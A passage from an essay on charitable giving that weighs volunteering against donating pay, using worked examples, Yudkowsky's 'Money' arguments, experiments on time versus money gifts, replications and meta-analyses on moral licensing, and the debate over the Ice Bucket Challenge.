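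If the lawyer takes the pledge, she does acquire a duty to give effectively, because she has promised to. She would break that promise by sending part of her pledged 10% to the food bank while believing that another charity would do far more with it, but not by volunteering there on a Saturday.

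## Is volunteering less effective than donating?

The case against the lawyer rests on the supposition that C does far more good than B. If serving at the food bank does as much good as giving away five hours' pay, the charge against her fails on every view discussed so far. Three quantities decide which does more:

- w, her take-home pay for one more hour of work
- h, what an hour of her help is worth to the food bank, in dollars
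- k, how many times as much good a dollar does at the other charity as at the food bank

An hour of volunteering does as much good as giving the food bank h dollars. An hour's pay given to the other charity does as much good as giving the food bank k × w dollars. So volunteering does more good if and only if h > k × w.

Suppose the lawyer earns $150 an hour and keeps $100 after tax. *Why Do People Volunteer?* (Brown, Meer and Williams, 2013) cites an estimate that Americans volunteered 8.1 billion hours in 2010, worth nearly $173 billion, or about $21 an hour. This is an old average over every kind of volunteering, so valuing an hour of serving food at $20 is a rough assumption. At that rate, five hours of her help are worth $100 to the food bank, while five hours of legal work earn her $500 after tax. Even if she gave that money to the same food bank, she would do five times as much good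 as by serving there. If she could deduct the gift from her taxable income, she could give the full $750.

For C to be 100 times as good as B, as in the earlier examples, a dollar would have to do 20 times as much good at the other charity as at the food bank. That ratio may be too high. But B does more good than C only if k is below 0.2, meaning that a dollar does over five times as much good at the food bank as at the other charity.

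That is a lot to ask if the other charity is among the best. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, puts the average cost of saving a life at from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for malaria nets. The lawyer's $500 would buy about 80 nets, and saving a life would take seven to eleven Saturdays' pay, close to the ten assumed earlier.

Newer figures are similar. In August 2026 Coefficient Giving (2026), a large grantmaker, announced a $276 million joint grant with GiveWell for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects it to prevent about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. Coefficient Giving has also raised its 2026 funding for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, which could leave small donors with less promising opportunities. If the cost of saving a life rose to $11,000, the lawyer would need 22 Saturdays instead.

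GiveWell also asks what would have happened without its money. Its *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* estimates that half of the grant's 92 million nets would have been distributed anyway. The same question applies to volunteer shifts. Portland State University's *PSU study finds people prefer to donate time* describes soup kitchens as flooded with offers of help every holiday season. If somebody else would have taken the lawyer's place in December, her afternoon adds almost nothing.

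### When volunteering does more good

The ranking changes with the person and the work. The dollar figures below are assumptions chosen to show where it reverses.

| Volunteer | Take-home pay per extra hour (w) | Value of an hour's help (h) | Volunteering does more good if k is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer serving food | $100 | $20 | below 0.2 |
| Lawyer taking a shift someone else would have filled | $100 | $0 | never |
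| Low-paid worker serving food | $12 | $20 | below about 1.7 |
| Worker who can't get extra paid hours, serving food | $0 | $20 | any value |
| Lawyer doing legal work the food bank would have had to buy | $100 | $300 | below 3 |

The low-paid worker helps the food bank more by volunteering than by donating her pay, because her five hours are worth $100 to it and would earn her only $60. Tax is one reason for the difference. The food bank would have to pay the full wage to hire someone at her rate, but she can give only what she takes home, unless she can deduct the gift. Her $60 could instead buy ten malaria nets, though. If a dollar does more than 1.7 times as much good at the malaria charity, she does more good by working and donating her pay, as the lawyer does. If the ratio is 1.5, which is roughly what many donors believe it to be between charities, she does more good by volunteering,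 while the lawyer still does more by giving.

Yudkowsky's *Money* makes an exception for people who can't sell more of their time. A retired person, or an employee on a fixed salary, can't choose C. She could still donate some of her savings, but that would take money rather than a free afternoon, and she could do both. She may also have a choice of places to volunteer, some of which may do much more with her time than others.

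Many salaried lawyers are somewhere in between. Suppose five extra hours at the office give a lawyer a one-in-twenty chance of a bonus worth $1,000 after tax. Her expected pay for the afternoon is $50, or $10 an hour, so serving food does more good if k is below 2. The standard example therefore works best for people who are paid by the hour.

Yudkowsky's other exception is for scarce skills. If the food bank needs a lawyer and would have to pay $300 an hour for one, five hours of her legal work are worth $1,500 to it, three times her take-home pay. A charity ten times as effective could still do more with her $500. But if she offered the same legal work to the more effective charity, volunteering would do three times as much good as giving it her pay. Yudkowsky has in mind a solid block of high-priority work, because he doesn't think anything gets done when an hour of legal help is constantly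 delayed and spread over three weeks. The charity must also need the advice, because advice it would never have paid $300 an hour for may be worth much less to it.

Commenters on his essay suggested that Wikipedia benefits more from time than from money. One of them, a volunteer press contact for the foundation behind it, said the foundation had very few staff for hundreds of thousands of volunteers and wanted people's knowledge even more than their money. Another pointed out that an expert can improve an article in five minutes, whereas hiring someone to write about an obscure topic makes little sense. Wikipedia does still need money for servers and the people who run them.

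The same question arises about whole careers. *Lawyering to Give* (2014) describes an argument by Bill Barlow in the *Harvard Law Record* that a corporate lawyer who gives 25% of her income to the best charities does more good than one in public interest work. The writers Sima Atri and Elie Mystal firmly rejected it. The question is difficult partly because market prices are a bad measure of h when the client is poor. A tenant facing eviction may be unable to pay $300 for an hour of legal help that keeps her in her home, but that doesn't make the help worth less than $300.

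### What an afternoon can lead to

These figures count only the help given on the day. Volunteers also learn how a charity works, bring their friends and get to know their neighbours, and they may give more money later. The lawyer might discover that the food bank needs legal advice more than unskilled help, which would move her from the top row of the table to the bottom.

Such benefits can be large enough to change the answer. Serving at the food bank does $400 less good than giving it her pay. She could make up the difference by recruiting four friends who would otherwise have stayed at home, if each serves for five hours. If she could instead give her pay to a charity ten times as effective, her afternoon does as much good as $10 given there, so the shortfall is $490. But suppose she takes home $200,000 a year, and the afternoon makes her 2.5 percentage points more likely to start giving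 10% of her take-home pay to that charity. That adds $500 to her expected gifts in the first year alone.

A first visit could plausibly have an effect of that size, but the fiftieth probably won't, since by then she will have learned most of what she can and asked most of her friends. Working for charity may have side effects too. If colleagues ask why she is at the office on a Saturday, some may start giving. So only the difference between the side effects of B and C counts in favour of B.

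There is little evidence on how volunteering affects later gifts. Live Science's *Asked to Volunteer Time, People Give Money* reports studies in the *Journal of Consumer Research* on how a request for time affects gifts of money. The researchers suggested that thinking about time brings personal happiness to mind, while thinking about money makes people more calculating. But people who are asked to volunteer may never do it, so these studies don't show how volunteering itself affects giving. Brown and colleagues found no consensus in earlier research on whether gifts of time and money go together or replace each other. The experiments on moral licensing bear on whether volunteering makes people *less* generous afterwards.

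### Yudkowsky's case for money

*Money* (2009) argues that the lawyer's pay should usually do more good than her labour. Yudkowsky begins with an idea he credits to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, that a rational agent divides its resources so that one more unit would do about as much good in any use. Otherwise, the agent could do better by moving a unit between uses. This requires a common measure of value, and he writes that in our society that measure is money.

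He then appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that people produce most in total when each does what they are relatively best at and they trade the results. The lawyer may be the fastest soup server in town, but she still does more for the kitchen by practising law and paying someone else to serve. Yudkowsky points out that nobody raises their own cattle just because it feels less painful than paying for beef, and he thinks people who really want a soup kitchen to succeed should be just as practical. He rejects the idea that giving "mere money" shows less care than turning up in person, because a cheque represents all the hours the donor worked to earn it.

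This is a good argument about efficiency, subject to the exceptions above. Taken alone, it supports giving money to the soup kitchen but gives no reason to choose a charity abroad instead, because comparative advantage does not affect k.

The next day Yudkowsky published *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately*, which is more sympathetic to volunteers. "Warm fuzzies" are the good feelings people get from helping, and "utilons" are units of good done. He argues that people who seek fuzzies, utilons and social status from a single gift do badly at all three. His example is a billionaire who writes a $10 million cheque to a breast cancer charity. The gift won't feel as good as changing one person's life face to face or impress people at parties as much as funding a fashionable prize would, and other charities could do far more with the money.

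He advises the billionaire to make three separate purchases. She should anonymously give $10,000 to a struggling student about to drop out of college, for the good feeling. She should give $100,000 to something stylish, for status, and boast about it for years. She should give the rest wherever she coldly calculates it will do the most expected good. He suggests spending at least 20 times as much on doing good as on good feelings. People without a fortune can get their good feelings by holding doors open or volunteering at a soup kitchen, as long as they don't confuse this with their main effort to do good.

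He doesn't give ordinary people a ratio, and the billionaire's ratio would be harsh for the lawyer. Each afternoon at the food bank costs her $500 in pay, so she would have to donate $10,000 for each one. If she gave 10% of a $200,000 income, she could volunteer two afternoons a year. The general advice is easier to follow, since it lets her keep some Saturdays at the food bank if she also gives effectively. Tomasik (2009), in *Yudkowsky on "Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately"*, presents this advice as an alternative to demanding that people maximise with every cent, which may be too much to expect of them.

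The advice assumes that a good deed still feels good when you know you are doing it for the feeling. When Yudkowsky knocked on a stranger's door to report an open car boot, the thanks cheered him up even though he regarded the act as partly selfish. He allowed that other people may differ.

### Why people give time when money would do more

*Things I Wish They'd Taught Me When I Was Younger* suggests that a lawyer who volunteers at a soup kitchen instead of giving money may care mainly about feeling good or being seen to do good. Researchers can test whether being seen matters by having people act in private.

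Brown and colleagues recruited 414 students at Texas A&M University. Each student chose one of ten charities and spent up to 75 minutes moving sliders on a screen to target positions, earning 3 or 4 cents per slider. Some could switch at any time between earning for themselves and earning for the charity, which the researchers treated as giving time. Others earned only for themselves and could give away some of the money at the end. Another group could do both. All the students did the same task, made their choices privately, and never met the people the charity helped.

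| Ways to give, at 3 cents a slider | Gave something | Average share of earnings given |
|---|---|---|
| Time only | 72% | 20% |
| Money only, at the end | 31% | 5% |
| Money only, at any point | 57% | 12% |

The last row shows that part of the difference came from having more chances to give, but a gap remained. When students could give in both ways at equal rates, about three quarters of what they gave came from working directly for the charity. When they earned 4 cents for themselves but only 3 for the charity, they could have given a third more by working for themselves and donating the money. Even so, just over half of what they gave came from working for the charity.

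The researchers' explanation is that gifts of time produce more *warm glow*, the satisfaction of giving regardless of what the gift achieves. They admit that loss aversion is hard to rule out, since handing over money you have already earned may hurt more than never receiving it. Either explanation is a problem for Yudkowsky's claim that our spending shows how much we care. Students who could give only time gave nearly four times as large a share of their earnings as students who could give only money at the end, and one randomly chosen group is unlikely to have cared that much more than the other.

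The results are weaker evidence about food banks than they look. "Giving time" here meant doing ordinary paid work and having the wages go straight to charity, which is much closer to C than to B. A lawyer who finds it painful to write a $500 cheque might be happier to think of Saturday's paid work as her shift for the malaria charity and have her wages sent there directly. Also, an hour for the charity in the experiment was always worth at least 75% of an hour for oneself, while the lawyer's help at the food bank is worth 20% of her pay.

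In *The Price of Warm Glow*, Lilley and Slonim (2013) tested larger gaps. They gave 100 University of Sydney students $15 or $25 and 40 minutes to stuff envelopes, either for a private firm that paid them or for a charity that educates children in Uganda. Each student made 24 choices about how much money and time to give, with different rates of pay, taxes and matching donations. A computer then picked one choice to carry out. Money was the more efficient gift in two thirds of the choices and time in the rest. Before starting, the students had to complete exercises showing that some gifts cost more than others for the same result.

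The researchers measured waste by comparing what a student gave up with the least she could have given up for the same benefit to the charity. In one of their examples, a student has $15 and 40 minutes to stuff envelopes. She stuffs one a minute, and each earns 30 cents for her or the charity. A donor adds 50% to any money she gives. She gives $5 and 30 minutes, so the charity gets $7.50 from the money and $9 from the work, and she ends up with $13. If she had worked all 40 minutes for herself and given $11, the charity would have received the same $16.50 and she would have had $16. She gave up $14 when $11 would have been enough, so she wasted $3, or 21% of what she gave up.

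That was also the average among students who saw a certificate showing the money and minutes they had given. Among those whose certificate showed the total value to the charity, the average fell to 16%. But this group also gave less money and time, so the charity received about a tenth less. Lilley and Slonim conclude that charities may be wise not to tell volunteers how little their labour is worth.

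No student who gave always used the more efficient method. They seem to have wanted to give some time and some money, rather than simply preferring to give time, because they wasted just as much at the lowest rate of pay, where time was the better gift and many gave money anyway. On the same measure, the lawyer at the food bank wastes 80% of her sacrifice, since she gives up $500 to provide help that $100 would have bought. No choice in the experiment could waste that much, so it doesn't show how many people would accept such a loss if they saw it clearly.

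### Does enjoying it justify it?

On Pummer's account, the lawyer's enjoyment of the food bank could make B permissible if she would lose enough by switching to C.

Suppose she would pay up to $100 to spend Saturday at the food bank rather than at the office. She could work the five hours, keep $100 to spend on something else she enjoys, and donate $400. She would be as well off as if she had volunteered, and the food bank would get four times as much from her. Pummer's weakest principle, which covers only alternatives that require no extra sacrifice, would then count against B after all. It would no longer do so only if she would pay more than $400 to volunteer rather than work, or more than $490 if she could give to a charity ten times as effective.

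This assumes that money can make up for what she loses. It may do so for a pleasant afternoon, but not for the only company she has all week, or for a friendship with someone she sees nowhere else. Under Chappell's effort rule, the question would instead be how hard it is for her to go to the office, and no amount of money spent afterwards makes that easier.

The lawyer has a weaker excuse for volunteering instead of donating if she does it for the warm glow of helping than if she does it for the company. If she enjoys the food bank because she believes she does a lot of good there, learning how much more good she could do by donating her pay may spoil her enjoyment. It would also be odd for her to justify helping people less by the satisfaction she gets from helping them.

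Much depends on what the volunteer would otherwise have done with the afternoon. Brown and colleagues cite a 2011 survey in which about 5% of American full-time workers over 25 volunteered on a given day, for a little over two hours on average, with almost no difference between the lowest-paid and highest-paid quarters. If high earners were choosing between volunteering and working extra hours to donate the pay, we would expect them to volunteer less, since they could do more good by donating. Perhaps many are choosing between volunteering and a free afternoon. A lawyer who has already worked fifty hours that week, and wouldn't have gone to the office on Saturday, gives the food bank $100 worth of help that nobody would otherwise have received.

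## Does one good deed make people less generous later?

After volunteering at the food bank on Saturday, the lawyer may give less to other charities. Her five hours give the food bank $100 worth of help, which does as much good as $10 at a charity ten times as effective. If volunteering leads her to give that charity $11 less over the next few months, her afternoon has done slightly more harm than good. If she gives $11 more instead, it has done over twice as much good as her help to the food bank alone. Psychologists have predicted both effects, and for years most of the published experiments on moral licensing suggested that she would give less.

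### Credits, credentials and consistency

There are two main accounts of how a good deed could make later bad behaviour more likely. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, compare *moral credits* to money in the bank. People build up a balance by doing good and spend it by behaving badly. The bad act still looks bad, but people forgive it more easily until the balance runs out.

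*Moral credentials* change how the later act looks. Xiao and colleagues retell an old observation that restaurants with a dress code were more likely to turn away a Black couple who broke it after turning away a white couple. The earlier refusal made the later one look like a fair application of the rule. Credentials should work best when the later act is ambiguous, because a clear wrong such as theft looks wrong however well the person has behaved before.

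Suppose the lawyer refuses her friend's appeal for the malaria charity on Sunday. If credits explain her refusal, she thinks it is a little mean but feels that Saturday's volunteering makes up for it. If credentials explain it, refusing doesn't seem mean to her at all, because she has just spent five hours at a food bank and so sees herself as obviously generous. She concludes that she must be short of money or tired of being asked.

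The opposite prediction is *consistency*. According to self-perception theory, people work out what they are like partly from what they do. After Saturday the lawyer sees herself as someone who helps, so on Sunday she says yes. Fundraisers use this when they ask for a small favour before a large one, which is called the foot-in-the-door technique. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1979 experiment in which people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood.

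Several researchers have tried to work out when each effect occurs. Mullen and Monin (2016), in *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*, concluded that people tend to be consistent when they think abstractly about the values behind a good deed, and to license themselves when they think concretely about what they have achieved. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, list further conditions from single studies. Recent deeds and deeds that required no sacrifice seem to lead to licensing, while older deeds and deeds that required sacrifice seem to lead to consistency. The lawyer's Saturday was both recent and a sacrifice, so we can't clearly predict her behavior from this list. With enough conditions of this kind, a researcher can explain any result afterwards, so the most useful experiments are those in which the researchers committed to a prediction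 and an analysis in advance.

### The first experiments and their replications

Benoît Monin and Dale Miller published the founding experiments on moral licensing in 2001. In one, Princeton students judged whether five statements about women were right or wrong. Some students read blatantly sexist versions, such as that *most* women are better off at home with the children, while others read milder versions about *some* women. The blatant versions gave students more to disagree with, and so a better chance to show that they were not sexist. All the students then imagined hiring a representative for a small cement company, a job that required aggressive bargaining, and said whether a man or a woman would suit it better. Men who had read the blatant statements favoured a man more strongly than men who had read the mild ones.

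The difference was *d* = 0.87 among men and 0.10 among women. Researchers calculate *d* by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals within a group vary. If a *d* of 0.87 is right and both groups' answers follow a bell curve, a man picked at random from the group with the blatant statements would favour a man more strongly than one picked at random from the other group would about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

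In Monin and Miller's next experiment, participants chose one of five job applicants. The outstanding applicant was a white woman, a Black man or a white man, depending on the group. Participants who had been able to pick an outstanding woman or Black man later expressed a stronger preference for a man or a white person for a different job. The effect appeared even when the researchers included participants who had not picked the outstanding applicant.

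These experiments were about prejudice. Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009) tested the idea on charitable giving. They asked 46 people to write short stories about themselves using positive words such as "generous", negative words such as "greedy", or neutral words such as "keys". Participants could then pledge a small donation to a good cause. Those who used positive words pledged less than those who used neutral ones, with a *d* of 0.62. In another experiment, 46 people imagined managing a factory and decided how much of the time to run its costly pollution filters. The positive group ran them less, with a *d* of 0.59.

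The groups in these two experiments had only 14 to 17 people each. In *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues (2014) calculated that the true effect of positive stories compared with neutral ones could plausibly lie between -0.11 and 1.35 for donations, and between -0.12 and 1.30 for the filters. Both ranges include zero, so even in the original experiments this comparison leaves open the possibility that there was no licensing.

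Blanken and colleagues repeated the donation experiment with 105 Dutch students and the factory experiment with 150, then ran both online with 940 Americans. None of the three attempts found licensing. When they combined their results with the two originals, the average effect was 0.07, with a range from -0.20 to 0.35. The only significant result was that Americans who had written about themselves in negative words pledged more than the others, which psychologists call moral cleansing. In all three attempts, about half of the participants ignored the instructions, for example by writing about someone else, but there was still no licensing among those who did write about their own good traits. Ferguson and colleagues cite another experiment in which the same writing task made people more helpful, which is consistency rather than licensing.

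Monin and Miller's results have held up slightly better. An international project repeated the experiment with the sexist statements on 3,134 people and found the effect, but it was small (*d* of about 0.15). Xiao and colleagues repeated the experiment with the job applicants on 932 Americans, in a study that reviewers had approved before any data were collected. The effect was close to zero when the later question was about race. When the question was about gender, participants who had been able to hire an outstanding woman favoured men *less* than the others did. A general tendency in human psychology should still appear two decades later, even though attitudes to hiring may have changed since 2001.

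A single replication can always be unlucky in the study it picks. Donnelly and colleagues therefore chose at random. From 224 articles, they identified about 110 experiments that they could run online, drew a random selection, and gave each one to a doctoral student, with another student to check the work. They registered their methods in advance and used 2.5 times as many participants as the originals. Their main analysis covered 25 findings:

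| Result | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency | 4% | 20% |
| No significant effect | 24% | 72% |

The 8% is two findings, one of them only marginally significant. Neither was about giving to charity, while three of the five findings of consistency were. The median original study had a 59% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it reported, but only an 11% chance of detecting one as large as the replication found.

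### What the combined studies show

A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments. Blanken and two colleagues published the first large one on licensing in 2015. It covered 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found a *d* of 0.31. That average is only as reliable as the studies behind it. Xiao and colleagues cite an estimate that the typical study had about 131 participants. With 65 people in each of two groups, a result is statistically significant only if *d* is about 0.35 or more. If researchers published only significant results in favour of licensing, the average published effect would be above 0.35 even if the true effect were zero.

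Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for this. They first checked the entries in a later meta-analysis that had found an effect of 0.32. It had recorded one experiment on green shopping as an effect of 3.2 or 3.5, when the correct figure was about 0.5. Both meta-analyses had also entered Blanken and colleagues' three failed replications with the wrong sign. Correcting these and other errors lowered the average effect to 0.27.

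Kuper and Bott then applied two corrections for missing studies. The first fits a line through the studies' results against their precision and extends it to an imaginary study with no sampling error. It gave an effect of -0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The second estimates how likely non-significant results were to be published, then calculates what the average would have been if significance had not affected publication. It gave 0.18. They suspected that the first figure might be too low and the second too high, so a small effect remained possible.

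Ferguson and colleagues also noticed that the earlier meta-analyses had included only studies whose researchers predicted licensing, leaving out equally good tests whose researchers expected something else. They combined both kinds of study, which gave them 217 results from 31,242 people. They found reliable licensing only when the later behaviour was bad, such as cheating (*g* = 0.25, where *g* is *d* with a small correction for sample size). They found reliable consistency only in foot-in-the-door studies with helpful requests, where the effect was larger (*g* = 0.44).

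Refusing a charitable appeal would mean the lawyer was doing less of something good, not cheating, and Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable licensing for behaviour of that kind. A request for money that follows a request for time is closer to the foot-in-the-door technique.

A 2025 meta-analysis in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* instead divides the studies by whether participants were observed. After correction for publication bias, the estimated effect was *g* = 0.51 for observed participants and -0.01 for unobserved ones. For unobserved participants, the data fit the hypothesis of no effect better than the hypothesis of an effect. This is stronger evidence against an effect than a failure to find one, which can happen simply because a study is too small.

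The next table converts the main estimates into the chance that a randomly chosen person who had done something good, or been credited with it, then behaved less well than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group. As before, the conversion assumes that behavior in each group follows a bell curve.

| Estimate | Effect size | Chance of behaving less well |
|---|---|---|
| Monin and Miller, men only | 0.87 | 73% |
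| Sachdeva and colleagues, donations | 0.62 | 67% |
| 2015 meta-analysis | 0.31 | 59% |
| Kuper and Bott, higher estimate | 0.18 | 55% |
| Kuper and Bott, lower estimate | -0.05 | 49% |
| 2025 meta-analysis, observed | 0.51 | 64% |
| 2025 meta-analysis, not observed | -0.01 | 50% |

Suppose gifts to an appeal average $50, with a standard deviation of $40. An effect of 0.51 would reduce the average by about $20, an effect of 0.18 would reduce it by about $7, and an effect of -0.01 would barely change it.

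If observation makes the difference, licensing is mostly about reputation. People who have shown others that they are good can risk looking a little worse, but they don't privately weigh their past good deeds against later ones. This would also explain some of the failed replications, since Donnelly and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues worked entirely online, where nobody was watching. The lawyer's fellow volunteers see her at the food bank. On this account, she might find it easier to refuse a friend who knows how she spent Saturday, but a monthly payment that nobody sees should stay the same.

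The figure of 0.51 calls for caution. Nobody assigned the studies at random to be observed or unobserved, so they may differ in other ways, such as their size or the behaviour they measured. Xiao and colleagues also tested the idea more directly and found no sign that credentials matter more to people who care a lot about their reputation, although they had not planned for enough participants to settle the question.

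### Are good people good at everything?

Some effective altruists have concluded that moral licensing doesn't exist. They cite the failed replications and observe that the people they know who are unusually good in one way tend to be good in others. This observation is probably true, but it is compatible with licensing. Sanders and Hauser (2020), in *When doing good makes us do bad*, point out that a third factor, which they call kindness, may make the same people generous with money and patient with friends. The lawyer might give more than her neighbours every month of the year and still give less in the months when she volunteers.

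The sceptics have a better reply to the evidence from everyday life. Ferguson and colleagues list a 2014 study by Hofmann and colleagues among the demonstrations of licensing. More than 1,000 people answered messages several times a day about good and bad acts they had recently done or seen. Those who reported a good deed were less likely to report another later that day. But people plan many of their good deeds, so someone who visited a lonely relative in the morning may have no others planned for that day. The difference was also small, around 5% by one sceptic's reading.

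The sceptics worry that believing in licensing is itself harmful. Some people have hesitated to donate a kidney for fear it would make them behave worse in other ways. Even the highest estimates in the table don't support that fear, because they come from small choices made minutes after a small good deed, and nobody has shown that the effect grows with the size of the deed.

### Volunteering first, money later

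Few of these experiments resemble the lawyer's weekend of serving food for five hours and then turning down a charity. In some, participants only wrote a flattering story about themselves, and some measured preference for a male salesman instead of willingness to give.

In laboratory and field experiments, Sanders and Hauser tested whether giving time to charity makes people more or less likely to give money afterwards. They nudged some people to volunteer more, so that they could separate the effect of volunteering from differences between people who volunteer and people who don't. The people they nudged were later less generous with their money. Sanders and Hauser suggest that a charity may have to choose between asking its supporters for more time and asking them for more money.

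They also found an exception. Later gifts didn't fall in the same way when people had helped at something like a workplace bake sale to raise awareness of a charity, instead of working for the charity itself. This held even when the employer matched their efforts with cash. The credits account doesn't easily explain this, because matched baking earns money for the charity and so should build up moral credit. Perhaps people regard an office bake sale as part of work and not as their own good deed. Or perhaps volunteers who have worked for a charity feel that they have already given it their share, in which case they are budgeting between time and money, not acting on a sense of moral licence.

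This is the most relevant evidence for licensing in charity, but it is hard to know how much weight to give it. Sanders and Hauser call it a small number of studies in a wider debate. They described the work in a short article, part of a series about papers that had been "languishing without being released", and gave no sample sizes or amounts. Without the amounts, we can't tell whether volunteers gave 2% less or 50% less, and that difference could determine whether the lawyer's Saturday did any good overall.

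Other experiments on giving have produced the opposite result. *Altruism begets altruism* describes one that also used a nudge. The researchers made giving the default for some participants in the first round, then let everyone choose again in a second. Among people who gave in the first round because of the default, the chance of giving in the second rose by 40 percentage points, or 200%, which implies an increase from about 20% to about 60%. Ferguson and colleagues describe a 2020 replication by Rotella and Barclay in which people who recalled a good deed of their own gave *more* to charity than people who recalled a bad or neutral one.

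So the nudge can't be why Sanders and Hauser's volunteers gave less. A more likely reason is that they switched from giving time to giving money. The participants in *Altruism begets altruism* made the same kind of choice twice, so they could form a habit. If that is right, an afternoon at the food bank should make the lawyer more willing to volunteer again and perhaps less willing to give money. This is a guess, though, because the two sets of experiments differ in many other ways.

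### Does one appeal take money from others?

Charities may lose gifts to one another even if moral licensing doesn't exist. A donor who sets aside $500 a year for good causes and gives $100 to a disaster appeal has $400 left for other causes. Economists ask whether people really have a fixed budget like this. Laura Gee and Jonathan Meer, who reviewed the research, call the evidence "decidedly mixed". They conclude that giving at one time doesn't seem to reduce giving later, but that the effect on other gifts made at about the same time is harder to summarise.

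Records of actual donations are more informative here than experiments with a few dollars. Civil Society's *Large fundraising appeals do not 'cannibalise' other donations, according to new study* reports on British donors who give through accounts at the Charities Aid Foundation. Their gifts to disaster appeals rose sharply in the first week and stayed well above average for nine more weeks. Their gifts to other charities did not fall below normal over the same period. The pattern was the same for the big television appeals.

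*Lift and Shift*, an economics working paper, finds that major appeals raise total donations but also change when people give to other charities. Someone who looks only at the weeks of the appeal could therefore mistake a postponed gift for a lost one, or miss a later fall in giving. Still, if the total rises, most of the money for the appeal can't have come from other charities.

People with charity accounts are probably more committed than most, and a disaster is an unusual reason to give. A social media craze attracts different people.

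### The Ice Bucket Challenge

In the summer of 2014, people filmed themselves pouring ice water over their heads, nominated friends to do the same, and gave money to the ALS Association. This American charity fights amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. Chicago Booth's *Beyond the Ice Bucket Challenge* reports that the challenge had raised more than $100 million from 3 million donors by September, compared with $2.8 million in the same period a year earlier.

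When the ice bucket challenge had so far raised $3 million, MacAskill published an article that SBS reprinted as *The cold, hard truth about the ice bucket challenge*. His main objection was "funding cannibalism", in which donations to one charity replace donations to others. His own organisation had found that 50 cents of every dollar it raised would have gone to charity anyway. He thought the proportion would be higher for most fundraising, because his organisation asked for unusually large commitments, and he bet that other charities had lost much more than $1.5 million.

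Suppose other charities lose *s* dollars for each dollar an appeal raises, and a dollar does *r* times as much good at the appeal's charity as it would have done at those others. The appeal does good overall if and only if *r* is greater than *s*. If *s* is 0.5, the ALS Association must be at least half as effective as the charities that lose out, or the challenge does harm. MacAskill thought this perfectly possible and said that nobody could know without serious investigation.

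MacAskill added moral licensing as a second reason for concern. He thought the challenge was ideal for producing it because people could show off their altruism in public while giving about $40 on average. In one of the two experiments he described, people who bought green products were more likely to lie and steal afterwards. Later researchers repeated that experiment with over 1,200 people in all and found no such effect. The public nature of the challenge is a better argument, given the 2025 meta-analysis's results on being observed. MacAskill also wrote that one good deed leads to another if people treat a gift as a first step towards making altruism part of who they are, and that campaigns should therefore ask for lasting commitments such as a pledge.

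One of the many replies to the article, Skepchick's *Throwing Cold Water on the Ice Bucket Challenge*, complained that MacAskill hadn't linked to the research behind his 50-cent figure, so readers couldn't tell what he based it on or which charities had supposedly lost money. He may also have misapplied the figure. A person who pledges a tenth of her income has to find thousands of dollars, and some of that will come from gifts she was already making, whereas she can find $40 by skipping a meal out. The share taken from other charities could therefore be lower for the ice bucket challenge than for the pledge.

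The Conversation's *Critics pour cold water on the Ice Bucket Challenge* defended the donors, arguing that mixed motives don't spoil a good result and that it is unfair to criticise someone for a meaningful gift to an important cause because another cause matters more. But it partly agreed with MacAskill, saying that choosing a cause with almost no impact over one with a great deal "seems wrong". MacAskill later admitted that he had made his points too hastily and that his tone was sometimes unnecessarily snarky.

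Several sets of figures now bear on whether other charities lost out:

- **Household survey.** *Social media charity campaigns and pro-social behaviour* uses a large British survey that follows the same people over time. Exposure to the challenge made people more likely to give money and more likely to volunteer. Most of the effects lasted less than a year. Cardiff University's *Ice Bucket Challenge increased charitable giving and volunteering* (2023) puts the number who gave because of it at around one million.
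- **Participants' own reports.** In a survey for the Charities Aid Foundation, which Blue & Green Tomorrow's *Ice Bucket Challenge boosts charitable giving* describes, one in six Britons had taken part. They gave nearly £5 on average, and most of the money was on top of what they had planned to give that year.
- **Online gifts.** UK Fundraising's *Ice Bucket Challenge success drives down average online gift in UK* gives an average of £78.59 for British online gifts in 2014, leaving out the challenge, which was 13% more than in 2013.
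- **National totals.** The journalist James Surowiecki, whose argument The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Ice Bucket Challenge No Fad but a Lasting Success* summarises, noted that American giving as a whole rose in 2014. He thought it likelier that people who normally give little or nothing had started to give.

The household survey is the best of these. It compares people who used social media with people who didn't, so its results are reliable only if the two groups were likely to change in the same way without the challenge. The rise in giving includes gifts to the challenge itself, so other charities may still have lost money. But volunteering also rose, which is the opposite of what licensing predicts. The other figures are weaker evidence. People are bad at knowing what they would otherwise have given, an average gift can rise while the number of gifts falls, and $100 million is only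 about 0.02% of what Americans now give in a year, far too little to show up in a national total. Together, these findings make it unlikely that other charities lost as much as half of what the challenge raised, though a smaller loss remains possible.

The value of *r* is harder to estimate. In a second article, *This week, let's dump a few ice buckets to wipe out malaria too*, published in Quartz, MacAskill compared the two diseases in quality-adjusted life-years, each equal to one year in full health. The drug riluzole, which slows ALS, buys one of these years for about $55,000. The same money spent on malaria nets would buy about 500. But insurers usually pay for riluzole, so donors to the ALS Association weren't funding it. The association pays for care, which can cost $200,000 per person per year, and for research. MacAskill expected the research to do more good in the long run than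 the care, but thought the same was true of research on malaria. Even so, he thought where to give was ultimately up to the donor.

Research did gain from the challenge. Surowiecki reported that the association had tripled its yearly research spending, and that the money had helped pay for what he considered a breakthrough study at Johns Hopkins University. Annual donations had stayed about 25% higher than before 2014. But a breakthrough in understanding a disease is still some way from a treatment, and it is difficult to estimate how many healthy years it might add.

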